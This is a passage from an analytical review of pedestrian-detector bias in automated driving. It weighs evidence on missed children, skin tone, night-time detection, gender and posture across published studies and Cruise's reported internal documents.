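The combined figures also slightly understate the gap between children and adults. The overall gap was 20.14 percentage points, but it was 22.45 points in daytime images and 25.48 points at night. The overall gap is smaller because a larger share of the adults than of the children appeared in night-time images, where detectors miss more people of any age.

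### How much of the gap is due to size?

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look small in the image. A person's height in pixels, h, depends on their real height H, their distance from the camera Z, and the focal length of the lens f, measured in pixels:

h = fH / Z

To a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall appears about 88 pixels tall from 40 metres away, and a child 1 metre tall appears 50 pixels tall. An adult would appear that small from 70 metres away.

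Detectors miss people much more often when they appear small in the image. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) lists the lowest miss rates that any detector had reached by October 2019 on Caltech, an American pedestrian benchmark. These were close to 0% for the people nearest the camera, 23% for people between 30 and 80 pixels tall, and 60% for those farthest away. The adult in the example above falls in the first group and the child in the second. Size alone could therefore produce a gap about as wide as the one Li and colleagues found.

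Their evidence for this explanation is a comparison of box sizes. The boxes of children, and of people the detectors missed, were all at most 400 pixels high and 200 wide. Some boxes of adults, and of people the detectors found, were larger.

This shows that both children and missed people tend to be small in the image, but not whether the detectors would have missed an adult of the same height in pixels just as often. Other differences between children and adults might matter too. Brandão notes that children run, play and bend down more, and that they are rare in the training data. In *Age Should Not Matter*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022) checked 5,000 boxes from a training set of 8.7 million and found that 3.4% contained a child and 53.7% an adult.

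#### Comparing people of equal height in pixels

The most direct test would be to group people into narrow bands of pixel height and compare miss rates for children and adults within each band. If the gap disappeared, size would be the likely cause; otherwise, researchers would have to look at posture, body proportions or training data.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a similar check for posture, splitting their pedestrians at 110 pixels and repeating their tests on the taller half to check that size did not explain the differences they had found. Li and colleagues' 50-pixel minimum is a much weaker control, because a child of 60 pixels and an adult of 300 both pass it. Brandão's near-view subset, chosen partly to separate age from size, has the same weakness.

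Comparing miss rates across bands would probably require more children. Dividing the 591 children into six equal bands leaves about 98 in each, so a miss rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

*Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* uses synthetic images to train a second model, which predicts whether a pedestrian should be detectable from factors such as contrast and how much of the body is hidden. When the detector misses pedestrians who should be detectable, those misses point to gaps in the training data. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, the method revealed biases related to pose, ethnicity and location. Adding pixel height to the factors could test the size explanation for children.

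#### Tests that change the size

Kogure and colleagues varied image resolution instead. Their detector, SSD, resizes every image to a fixed size before searching it. They trained it on equal numbers of adults and children at three image sizes, using three training-batch settings for each. At 150 by 150 pixels, it missed 17% to 21% of children and 14% to 15% of adults. At 600 by 600 pixels, it missed 15% of children and 13% to 14% of adults. The gap shrank from 2–7 percentage points to 1–2.

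This supports the size explanation, but the number of children is again very small. The published miss rates are consistent with a test set of 52 children, so the largest improvement, from 21.2% to 15.4%, would mean that three fewer children were missed.

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, in the driving simulator Carla, where they could fill a town with one type of pedestrian at a time and keep the weather constant. DETR did worse on child-sized figures than on adults. In clear weather, the largest gap in recall between body sizes was about 9 points, averaged over several overlap thresholds.

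In a comparison using only three pedestrian models for each body size, the average confidence of correct detections did not differ between body sizes for pedestrians close to the vehicle. That average leaves out anyone the detector missed completely. The result fits the idea that children's disadvantage fades once they fill enough of the image, but it does not measure miss rates at close range.

#### Comparing people at equal distance

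A more practical comparison, at equal distance, would show how much closer a car must get before it detects a child. The gap might be wider than in Li and colleagues' results, because the children in their sample probably stood closer to the camera than many of the adults. With the lens in the earlier example, their 50-pixel minimum would exclude a 1-metre child more than 40 metres away but keep an adult up to 70 metres away.

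A fast-moving car could still need to detect the excluded children. *Descriptor* (2026), a paper on a dataset that includes infrared images, uses 50 metres as the detection distance needed for emergency braking at 100 kilometres an hour. It calculates that a child 1 metre tall would be only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels tall at that distance, depending on which of two infrared sensors is used.

Few road tests measure detection distance directly. On a competition course, the student-built car in *Zeus* (2020) detected a child-sized dummy only within 15 metres, which the team attributed to the dummy's size and position on the road.

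### Is a gap caused by size still a safety failure?

A detector designer might argue that a gap caused by size is not bias, because a detector that finds everyone over 50 pixels tall applies the same rule to all. It would be just as likely to miss a short adult, or a tall one farther away. On this view, collecting more pictures of children would be the wrong remedy, and sharper cameras or larger input images would help more.

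Adjusting for height can explain why detectors miss children, which is useful for choosing a remedy, but it does not reduce the risk to the child. A child and an adult can stand at the same distance and in the same light, but a four-year-old cannot be as tall as an adult, so the adjustment also removes part of the disadvantage that children face. Carmakers choose the cameras, the resolution and the speed of the car, and they know that some pedestrians will be a metre tall. Brandão adds that many ethical theories would give children more protection than adults.

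A better defence is that an automated vehicle sees the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, and usually has lidar as well, as Brandão notes. A child missed at 60 metres may be easy to detect at 30. If a detector needs 50 pixels, the car in the earlier example detects the adult at 70 metres and the child at 40. At 50 kilometres an hour, it covers the 30 metres between those points in about two seconds.

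Whether those two seconds matter depends on the car's speed and where the child was. A 1-metre child who steps out from behind a parked car 15 metres away is already 133 pixels tall, so small size is unlikely to be the main problem. The delay is more serious on a faster road, where the car must start braking from farther away. A gap caused by size is still a safety failure when it leaves the car too little room to stop. The published miss rates do not show how often that happens, because they come from single images.

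### Attempts to reduce the gap

Kogure and colleagues tried to improve detection through self-training, in which a detector produces new training labels for itself. They began with an SSD detector trained on WSPD, a set of 2.8 million images. They ran it on Places365, a large collection of pictures of places, and treated the boxes it produced as correct labels for people. Together, the two sets had 3.5 million images and 9.7 million boxes. They trained a new detector on these, then finished training it on a small set of images with labels that humans had checked.

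| Training batch size | Adults missed, before | Adults missed, after | Children missed, before | Children missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 13.9% | 13.8% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| 128 | 13.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| 256 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 19.2% | 17.3% |

The miss rate for children fell at every batch size, while the rate for adults barely changed. But the largest drop, 3.9 points, amounts to only two fewer missed children, and the other two drops amount to one each. The same team's earlier workshop paper, *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (2021), reported improvements over a baseline detector of up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people. Self-training appears to improve detection of children, but it may improve detection of adults just as much.

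The team also tested whether the cause was a shortage of children in the training data. They added mirror images of the children but not of the adults. The miss rate for adults fell by between 1.2 and 2.4 points. For children it stayed the same at two batch sizes and fell by 1.9 points, or one child, at the third. Kogure and colleagues concluded that the amount of data was not the cause.

That conclusion is too strong. A mirrored picture shows the same child in the same pose and clothes, so it adds much less variety than a picture of a different child. With 52 children in the test set, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

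New pictures of children are harder to obtain. Brandão mentions privacy concerns and possible restrictions on photographing children in some countries. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) presents a dataset focused on pedestrians who are under-represented in most training data, with separate classes for children aged 1 to 16, elderly people and people with disabilities. A detector trained on it can therefore classify a pedestrian as a child, which ordinary pedestrian detectors do not do.

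A car that can tell a pedestrian is a child could leave more room. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to judge whether a pedestrian intends to give way, then adjusts the car's driving to the pedestrian's apparent age. In simulation, this reduced conflicts with children by 60% compared with driving the same way around everyone. The car must still detect the child first, so this approach cannot replace better detection.

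### Cruise's internal documents

On 6 November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal materials from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, about the risk to children. According to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, the report alleged that Cruise knew its cars had so much trouble recognising children in certain situations that they risked hitting them.

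InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue* quotes one of the documents: "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children." According to the same document, the cars might need to tell children from adults so that they could be more cautious around children, who are less predictable.

Cruise told The Intercept that it had the lowest tolerance for any risk of contact with children and gave their safety the highest priority.

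The passages that InsideEVs quotes concern whether a car can tell children from adults, whereas Li and colleagues measured how often detectors miss each group entirely. A car can detect every child but label them all as pedestrians, and so drive around a five-year-old as it would around an adult. The Intercept's broader claim, that the cars had trouble recognising children, could cover both problems. Without separate miss rates for children and adults, Cruise's system cannot be compared with the research detectors.

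US regulators were already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. In a letter to the company on 27 November, NHTSA (2023) asked for more information about allegations that the cars "may not be exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". The allegations it described were about pedestrians in general rather than children specifically.

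## Are people with darker skin missed more often?

Published tests do not show that camera-based detectors generally miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones. The belief that they do comes mainly from two studies. In a 2019 study, detectors drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, but scored almost the same for both groups when rough boxes were counted as correct. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.52 percentage points. In their revised paper, detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, by less than half a percentage point. The tests still cannot rule out a gap, because they include few darker-skinned people at night and both studies left out everyone who looked small in the image.

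### Labelling skin tone

Driving datasets mark where people are but do not record their skin tone, so researchers have to judge it from the images. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, did this for BDD100K, the collection of images from US cities. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type medical scale from 1975 that predicts how easily skin burns in sunlight. They counted types 1 to 3 as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker.

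The researchers first tried to label pedestrians of every size. Even the same annotator often gave different answers when shown the same person twice, largely because many of the people were tiny. The researchers therefore kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. For a standing person, a box of that size is roughly 160 pixels tall and 63 wide. An adult appears that tall from about 22 metres away through a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

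The researchers labelled the 487 people of this size in BDD100K's validation set themselves, counting 387 as lighter-skinned and 100 as darker-skinned. They paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the 4,979 in the training set. Three workers labelled each person as lighter-skinned, darker-skinned, impossible to tell or not a person. The researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it, which left 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people.

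Darker-skinned people made up 20.5% of the researchers' labels and 22% of the crowd workers'. Wilson and colleagues took this as some reassurance that both groups had used the categories in the same way. This is a weak check because the two sets of labels cover different people, and labellers can agree on the overall share while disagreeing about individuals.

The Fitzpatrick scale is also a poor fit for photographs. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) rejected it for *FACET*, a Meta benchmark of 32,000 photographs with 50,000 labelled people, because it has too little variety among darker tones and gives unreliable labels. They used the ten-tone Monk Skin Tone scale instead, which was designed for computer vision.

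Three trained annotators each chose at least two neighbouring tones for every person, and the dataset records how often each tone was chosen. This allows for how lighting changes the look of skin in a picture, and for how annotators' own skin tone influences the way they see other people's. The 2019 study used only two groups, so a problem that affected only people with the very darkest skin could go unnoticed in the average for types 4 to 6.

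### Less accurate boxes

Wilson and colleagues tested eight detectors on the 487 people in the validation set. Four were versions of Faster RCNN and four of Mask RCNN, a related design that also traces each object's outline. All eight were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

When a box needed an IoU of at least 0.75 to count, AP averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. All eight detectors scored higher for lighter-skinned people, by between 6 and 16 points. At an IoU of 0.5, the averages were 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people, and two of the detectors scored higher for darker-skinned people.

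This pattern means that the detectors placed or sized their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people, not that they failed to detect them. Suppose a person's box is 63 pixels wide and the detector draws a box of the right size but too far to one side. At a threshold of 0.5, the box counts as correct if it is off by no more than 21 pixels. At 0.75, the limit is 9 pixels. If the box is off by 15 pixels, the stricter threshold produces both a miss and a false positive, even though the detector found the person.

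A badly fitted box can still matter to a car that relies on cameras. If the car judges distance from the height of the box, a box that is 30% too short would make someone 20 metres away seem almost 29 metres away. That box has an IoU of 0.7, so it counts as a detection at the 0.5 threshold but not at 0.75. The AP figures do not show how many errors were of this kind and how many were harmless shifts to one side.

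Some of the gap may come from how annotators drew the boxes. According to Wilson and colleagues, BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while COCO's usually do not. A detector trained on COCO would therefore tend to draw too small a box around anyone carrying something. If the 100 darker-skinned people were carrying things more often, their scores would fall at the stricter threshold of 0.75. When the researchers trained one version of Faster RCNN on BDD100K, its gap at that threshold narrowed from 9.5 points to 6.3, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

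#### How much could be chance?

The researchers warned that their sample was too small to settle the question. They used a standard bound on how far a score from n people is likely to be from the true one, with δ as the accepted chance of being wrong:

error ≤ √[ ln(1/δ) / n ]

With δ at 0.05 and 100 people, the bound is 0.17, or 17 points of AP, which is wider than the 11-point gap. The bound assumes close to the worst case, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Even so, the researchers calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

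They argued that the gap was unlikely to be entirely spurious because it appeared with different detectors, learning rates and stages of training. But all of those tests on the validation set used the same 100 darker-skinned people. If a dozen of them were in awkward poses or carrying large bags, almost any detector would score lower for the group. They also trained their BDD100K detector ten times and reported the spread of its scores, but as they point out, this spread reflects randomness in training and does not measure how much the result would change with different pedestrians.

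### Obstruction, time of day and training weights

Wilson and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Detectors have more trouble with partly hidden people, so the gap could have arisen if darker-skinned people were hidden more often. Removing everyone who was partly hidden raised both groups' scores, but the gap at 0.75 grew slightly, from 11.2 points to 12.5.

In daytime images, the Faster RCNN detector trained on BDD100K had an AP of 63.9 for lighter-skinned people and 58.4 for darker-skinned people at an IoU of 0.75. At night the gap reversed, with 41.7 for lighter-skinned people and 53.2 for darker-skinned people. The night scores at an IoU of 0.5 were also higher for darker-skinned people, at 91.7 compared with 81.4.

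The researchers found no evidence that time of day caused the overall gap. This is reasonable, since the gap in daytime images alone was nearly as wide as in all images together. But the night-time comparison included 69 people with lighter skin and only 15 with darker skin, which is far too few to show whether darker-skinned pedestrians are easier or harder to detect at night.

The researchers also tested whether training gave too little weight to darker-skinned people. The training set had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so errors on lighter-skinned people made up more of the total that training reduces. The researchers retrained the detector several times, multiplying the errors on darker-skinned people by a larger number each time.

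| Weight on darker-skinned people | AP at IoU 0.75, lighter skin | AP at IoU 0.75, darker skin | Gap in favour of lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

The extra weight helped both groups, but it helped darker-skinned people only slightly more. With a weight of 3, the score rose by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and 3.6 points for lighter-skinned people. The gap therefore narrowed by 1.2 points, which is less than the spread in darker-skinned people's scores between training runs. Both groups may have improved because the weighted examples were all large, clear views of people, which would help the detector fit boxes to anyone close to the car. Wilson and colleagues concluded that reweighting can partly reduce the disparity, but their figures are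 better evidence of a general improvement than of a narrower gap.

### A larger sample in the appendix

Eight of the detectors were trained on COCO, not BDD100K, so the researchers could also test them on BDD100K's training images. This gave them a sample of 789 darker-skinned people instead of 100. The gap at 0.75 does not appear in these results, which are in the paper's appendix.

| People tested | Darker-skinned people | AP at IoU 0.5, lighter / darker | AP at IoU 0.75, lighter / darker |
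|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 100 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Training set | 789 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training set, without partly hidden people | 570 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that either the validation result was a sampling error or the two sets of images differ in some important way. When they removed partly hidden people from the training set, a 3.5-point gap in favour of lighter skin appeared at 0.75, and all eight detectors showed it. They write in the main text that the disparity persists on the larger set, but it does so only when partly hidden people are removed.

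According to a footnote, this unexpected result led the researchers to look at obstruction. A check chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one planned beforehand, because researchers who try several ways of dividing a sample will sometimes find a gap by chance.

At an IoU of 0.5, which is closer to a test of whether the detector found the person at all, all eight detectors scored higher for darker-skinned people on the larger set, with or without the partly hidden people. The 2019 study is therefore best read as showing that detectors may fit boxes slightly less well to darker-skinned people who are in plain view. It offers no good evidence that detectors overlook them.

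### A 7.52-point gap that disappeared

*Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, the original 2023 version of the paper by Li and colleagues, reported a much more alarming result. Across eight detectors, the average miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned ones. Pathiraja and colleagues cite this version, and the press release from King's College London still gives its figure and mentions darker-skinned pedestrians in the headline.

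The revised paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports average miss rates of 29.71% for darker-skinned people and 30.15% for lighter-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people are missed slightly more often, but the remaining difference of 0.44 percentage points is not statistically significant.

In their tables, Li and colleagues subtract the miss rate for darker-skinned people from the rate for lighter-skinned people, so a positive number means the detector missed lighter-skinned people more often. For age, they subtract the children's rate from the adults', so children's much higher miss rate appears as a negative number. Because these signs are easy to misread, the table below gives the revised results with the direction in words.

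| Detector | Lighter-skinned people missed | Darker-skinned people missed | Missed more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 5.21% | 3.80% | Lighter, by 1.41 points |
| RetinaNet | 8.33% | 4.44% | Lighter, by 3.90 points |
| Faster RCNN | 5.91% | 3.30% | Lighter, by 2.62 points |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.21% | 3.04% | Lighter, by 2.17 points |
| ALFNet | 42.55% | 43.98% | Darker, by 1.43 points |
| CSP | 61.38% | 64.77% | Darker, by 3.39 points |
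| MGAN | 52.94% | 54.88% | Darker, by 1.94 points |
| PRNet | 59.65% | 59.44% | Lighter, by 0.21 points |

Almost all of the change comes from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. In the original version, each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people, or 306 of 789. In the revision, YOLOX missed 3.80% (30 people) and RetinaNet missed 4.44% (35 people). Without those two detectors, the average gap in the original version would have been about 0.2 percentage points instead of 7.52.

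Li and colleagues do not explain the change where they present the new results or where they discuss threats to the study's validity. The original result depended on two identical figures that they have since replaced, so citing it as a current finding would be a mistake.

The revised average combines two groups of detectors whose gaps run in opposite directions. The four general detectors, at the top of the table, missed 6.2% of lighter-skinned people and 3.6% of darker-skinned people. The gap is statistically significant for RetinaNet, Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN, all of which missed lighter-skinned people more often. The four detectors designed for pedestrians missed 54.1% of lighter-skinned people and 55.8% of darker-skinned people, and none of their gaps is significant. Everyone in this sample was large in the image, so miss rates above half suggest that these detectors, or the thresholds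 they ran at, were poorly suited to BDD100K.

A sample this size could still hide a small difference. At a miss rate of about 30%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 3.6 points in either direction. A true gap of 7.52 points would probably have shown up.

#### The same people in both studies

Li and colleagues reused the skin-tone labels that crowd workers made for Wilson and colleagues, which is why both papers have exactly 3,513 of them. The two studies share these pedestrians and any labelling mistakes, so they should not count as independent evidence.

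On these 3,513 people, at an IoU of 0.5, the 2019 detectors also did slightly better on darker-skinned people, as the general detectors did in the revised paper. Obstruction probably explains part of this lead. When Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people, the lighter-skinned group shrank by 32% and the darker-skinned group by 28%, and the lead for darker-skinned people at that IoU fell from 2.5 points to 0.5. The general detectors may therefore have missed more lighter-skinned people partly because a larger share of them were obstructed.

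### Does poor light make a difference?

Li and colleagues divided their images by time of day, contrast and weather. Their revised results, averaged over all eight detectors, do not show that people with dark skin are hardest to detect on a dark street, although that seems plausible.

| Images | Lighter-skinned people missed | Darker-skinned people missed | Missed more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 27.31% | 27.16% | Lighter, by 0.15 points |
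| Night | 47.17% | 44.01% | Lighter, by 3.16 points |
| High contrast | 26.78% | 27.36% | Darker, by 0.58 points |
| Medium contrast | 30.42% | 29.63% | Lighter, by 0.80 points |
| Low contrast | 44.75% | 44.02% | Lighter, by 0.73 points |
| No rain | 25.49% | 25.89% | Darker, by 0.40 points |
| Rain | 45.67% | 44.93% | Lighter, by 0.73 points |

Detectors missed far more people, both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned, at night, in low contrast and in rain. The gaps between the two groups stayed small. The widest was at night, when detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often.

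The published percentages fit a night-time sample of 119 darker-skinned and 411 lighter-skinned people. RetinaNet missed 6 of the 119 and 55 of the 411, so it contributed a large share of the night-time gap. The detectors designed for pedestrians missed between 73% and 93% of each group at night, and miss rates that high limit how much the two groups can differ.

The samples for low contrast and rain are smaller still, with about 46 and 37 darker-skinned people. In low contrast, CSP missed 45 of the 46, a miss rate 7 points higher than for lighter-skinned people. RetinaNet missed only one, a rate 8 points lower than for lighter-skinned people. Because differences this large point in opposite directions for the same few dozen people, we can conclude little from the results for poor conditions.

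### Photographs and simulated streets

FACET has finer labels and many more people than BDD100K, but few of its pictures resemble those from a car's camera. Gustafson and colleagues chose photographs of people in 52 categories, such as guitarists, doctors and basketball players. They found that Faster RCNN's recall was highest for people with the lightest skin and lowest for those with the darkest.

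Pathiraja and colleagues found the same pattern with DETR, the transformer-based detector, which they also tested on artificially darkened copies of the photographs. DETR did best on the lightest skin tone and worst on the darkest at every level of brightness. FACET has far fewer people with darker skin, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 images for each tone. DETR still generally had higher recall for people with lighter skin, but it was about equally confident in its correct detections across all tones.

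Their recall is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Like the 2019 study's results at 0.75, it falls when a detector draws loose boxes as well as when it misses people. Either could explain the advantage for lighter skin.

The result also depends on which photographs are included. The researchers made a second comparison using only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, because a false positive in a group with mixed skin tones cannot be assigned to any one tone. In these images, DETR did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. Comparing tones 1 to 3 as a group with tones 8 to 10 gave the same reversal.

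Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that the detector may distribute boxes and confidence unevenly when people of different skin tones appear together. A simpler possibility is that pictures of mixed groups tend to be more crowded, so removing them changes the test's difficulty by a different amount for each tone. In either case, skin tone alone does not explain the scores.

FACET's annotators also recorded the light falling on each person. In dim light, DETR performed about equally well on people with lighter and darker skin. The advantage for lighter skin appeared in well-lit pictures, the opposite of what one would expect if darkness were the cause. The artificially darkened images are a weaker test of night driving because multiplying every pixel by the same factor dims the person and the background together, and does not reproduce headlight glare or the grainy noise of a camera at night.

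The researchers used the Carla simulator, where they could control the street and the weather, to compare figures with different skin tones in similar clothes. They varied the thickness of the fog, and skin tone made little difference at any thickness. The figures were fully clothed, so only their faces and hands showed, and maps of the pixels DETR relied on suggested that it used the whole body.

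This is the cleanest comparison of skin tone available, but it is very small. Carla's catalogue had so few suitable human figures that the researchers used only one for each skin tone, and they left skin tone out of their table of disparities for that reason. A difference in build or hairstyle between the figures could therefore hide a real effect or create a false one.

Later papers sometimes claim more than these experiments found. *RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025), a paper on training detectors without collecting images in one place, states that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often in fog or low light. Its next sentence cites Pathiraja and colleagues, who found little difference in fog and no clear gap in pictures taken in dim light.

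#### Why results for faces may not carry over

Evidence of bias is stronger for face detection software. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three commercial systems, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic ones. They added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion to more than 66,000 photographs, creating over 5 million test images, and measured how much each system's output changed from its output on the original photograph. The systems generally made more errors on people with darker skin and on people in dim light.

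A face detector can use little besides skin and facial features, while a pedestrian detector can also use a person's outline, clothes and legs. Dooley and colleagues also measured changes caused by distortion, treating each system's output on the clean image as correct, so a face missed in the clean image would not count as a miss. Their results are a good reason to test pedestrian detectors for the same problem, but don't show that those detectors have it.

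### Lidar and radar

All of these tests of pedestrian detectors used ordinary camera images. Skin tone should affect lidar and radar less, for physical reasons. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin darker, absorbs visible light strongly but absorbs longer wavelengths progressively less. Car lidars use near-infrared light, so the difference in brightness between lighter and darker skin should be smaller for them than for a camera. Most of the laser points on a pedestrian also usually land on clothing.

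Lidar also measures distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a somewhat weaker reflection from a nearby person still gives the right distance. At long range, the sensor could lose a few points. Car radar uses wavelengths of several millimetres, and its reflections from people depend mainly on the body's size, shape and water content, so skin pigment should make no practical difference.

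A car that combines all three sensors can therefore detect pedestrians in two ways that should barely depend on skin colour. How much these help depends on how the software combines the data. Pathiraja and colleagues argue that cameras play a critical role even in cars with lidar, because they provide the richest detail. If the software needs the camera to confirm that a cluster of laser points is a person, a weakness in the camera's detector could still cause the car to miss a pedestrian. Testing the same pedestrians with the camera alone and then with all the sensors would show whether it does.

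A vehicle that detects all pedestrians equally well could still be biased when it then decides whether to give way to them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests language models for this bias.

### The people nobody could label

The driving studies can compare miss rates by skin tone only for people whose skin annotators can see, and a larger sample of the same kind would not remove this limitation. Of the 4,979 people whom Wilson and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify, 1,466 ended up in neither skin-tone group because the workers could not tell, disagreed or did not think the box contained a person. Wilson and colleagues had already excluded more distant people by setting a minimum box size.

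A dark-skinned person on an unlit road is hard to detect, and their skin tone is hard to label. If annotators mark it as unknown, the detector can miss that person without affecting either group's miss rate. The same thing happens to lighter-skinned people in deep shadow, but probably less often. The published gaps could therefore understate the real difference in poor light, where the concern is greatest.

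Researchers could avoid having to judge skin tone from images by recording volunteers whose skin tone they had measured in advance. Each volunteer would wear the same clothes and stand at the same distances from the car, by day and by night. The labels would then be correct even when skin tone wasn't visible in the image, so researchers could count a detector's failures to detect people in the dark.

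## How do darkness, clothing, posture and obstruction change who is missed?

Camera-based detectors miss far more people at night than by day, and the increase is slightly larger for women than for men. They miss children at the highest rate both by day and at night, but the night-time tests include too few children to show whether darkness makes their disadvantage worse. Obstruction has a much larger effect than posture, especially when something hides a person's legs. Production cars brake for pedestrians at night far more often than they did in 2019, though some still fail when the person wears reflective clothing.

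### How darkness affects each sensor

A camera counts the light particles, or photons, that reach each pixel during an exposure. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies at random by about √N, so the ratio of signal to noise is:

N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has random variation of about 1%. With 100 photons at night, the variation is 10%. A coat 10% brighter than the road behind it is easy to pick out by day, but at night the difference is no larger than the noise in a single pixel.

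A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, someone walking across the road 20 metres away moves about 140 pixels a second in the image. During a 1/30-second exposure, that person moves almost 5 pixels, and their leg is only about 12 pixels wide.

Low-beam headlights point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so at a distance they light a pedestrian's legs and leave the head and shoulders dark. Someone in dark clothes against an unlit road may have almost no visible outline above the waist.

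Lidar has its own light source and may work slightly better at night, when no sunlight interferes with the returning pulses, although dark clothing can still reflect them weakly. Radar does not depend on light. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, normally tests braking for adult pedestrians in the dark, but its *Front crash prevention* allows daytime tests instead for vehicles that rely on radar alone.

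Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so they need no headlights or street lamps. People stand out best against cool surroundings and less well on a hot evening, when the road may be as warm as their clothes. Thermal images also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, which makes it especially hard to detect children at a distance.

### Women, men and children at night

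Li and colleagues labelled people's apparent gender as well as their age. By day, the eight detectors they tested missed 17.32% of women and 17.24% of men on average. At night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, a gap of 3.37 percentage points. All eight missed women more often than men at night, and six of these gaps were statistically significant.

Darkness affected the four general detectors very differently from the four designed for pedestrians. The table shows each group's average miss rates.

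| Group | General, day | General, night | Pedestrian, day | Pedestrian, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.8% | 7.9% | 27.6% | 58.5% |
| Women | 7.1% | 10.5% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| Adults | 8.1% | 12.7% | 29.5% | 62.7% |
| Children | 33.3% | 46.1% | 49.2% | 80.3% |

The general detectors' miss rate barely rose at night for men but rose by almost half for women. The pedestrian detectors did much worse at night on everyone, perhaps because public versions of these designs are often trained on the daytime images of CityPersons.

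The miss rate for all adults at night is higher than the average of the rates for men and women because many adults have no gender label, and those adults were evidently harder to detect. In the night-time EuroCity Persons images, annotators recorded an age for 4,233 people but a gender for only 2,583. They left out gender for 39% of people at night, compared with 27% in the collection's daytime images. Nobody knows how many of the people without a gender label were women, so the true gap between men and women at night could be larger or smaller than 3.37 points.

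On average, detectors missed 41.25% of children by day and 63.20% at night, compared with 18.80% and 37.72% of adults. The gap between children and adults was 3 percentage points wider at night, but the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The published percentages are consistent with a night-time sample of only 71 children, so the wider gap amounts to about two more missed children. These figures show that detectors miss many children at night, but they are weak evidence that darkness affects children more than adults.

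Image contrast had no consistent effect on the differences in miss rate between groups. The gap between children and adults was 18 percentage points in both high-contrast and low-contrast images and 21 points in medium-contrast images, while women's miss rate ranged from 0.9 points below men's to 1.6 points above. Rain raised miss rates for every group but left the gap between children and adults at about 21 points, though the sample included only about 20 children in the rain.

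Li and colleagues suggest brightening images or raising their contrast before running the detector. This might help a detector trained mainly on daytime images. But brightening amplifies the noise along with the person, and it cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

### Posture and hidden joints

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested whether detectors miss people more often in certain postures. They used 194,909 people, each more than 60 pixels tall, from EuroCity Persons, a dataset of images from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each person's body, such as the knees and wrists, and recorded whether each was visible. The researchers ran five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector.

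A program used the positions of people's joints to classify their posture. It counted legs as apart if a knee was bent by more than 12 degrees or if the legs spread from the hips by more than 10 degrees. Otherwise it counted them as together, which usually means the person is standing still. It counted arms as bent if at least one elbow was bent by 90 degrees or more. The direction a person faced came from the annotations.

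With a sample this large, even trivial gaps are statistically significant. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference between two miss rates, m₁ and m₂, regardless of how many people are in the sample:

h = 2 arcsin √m₁ − 2 arcsin √m₂

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. These are the averages over all eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the overall miss rate was 22.5%:

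| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap (points) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Arms fairly straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 | 0.12 |
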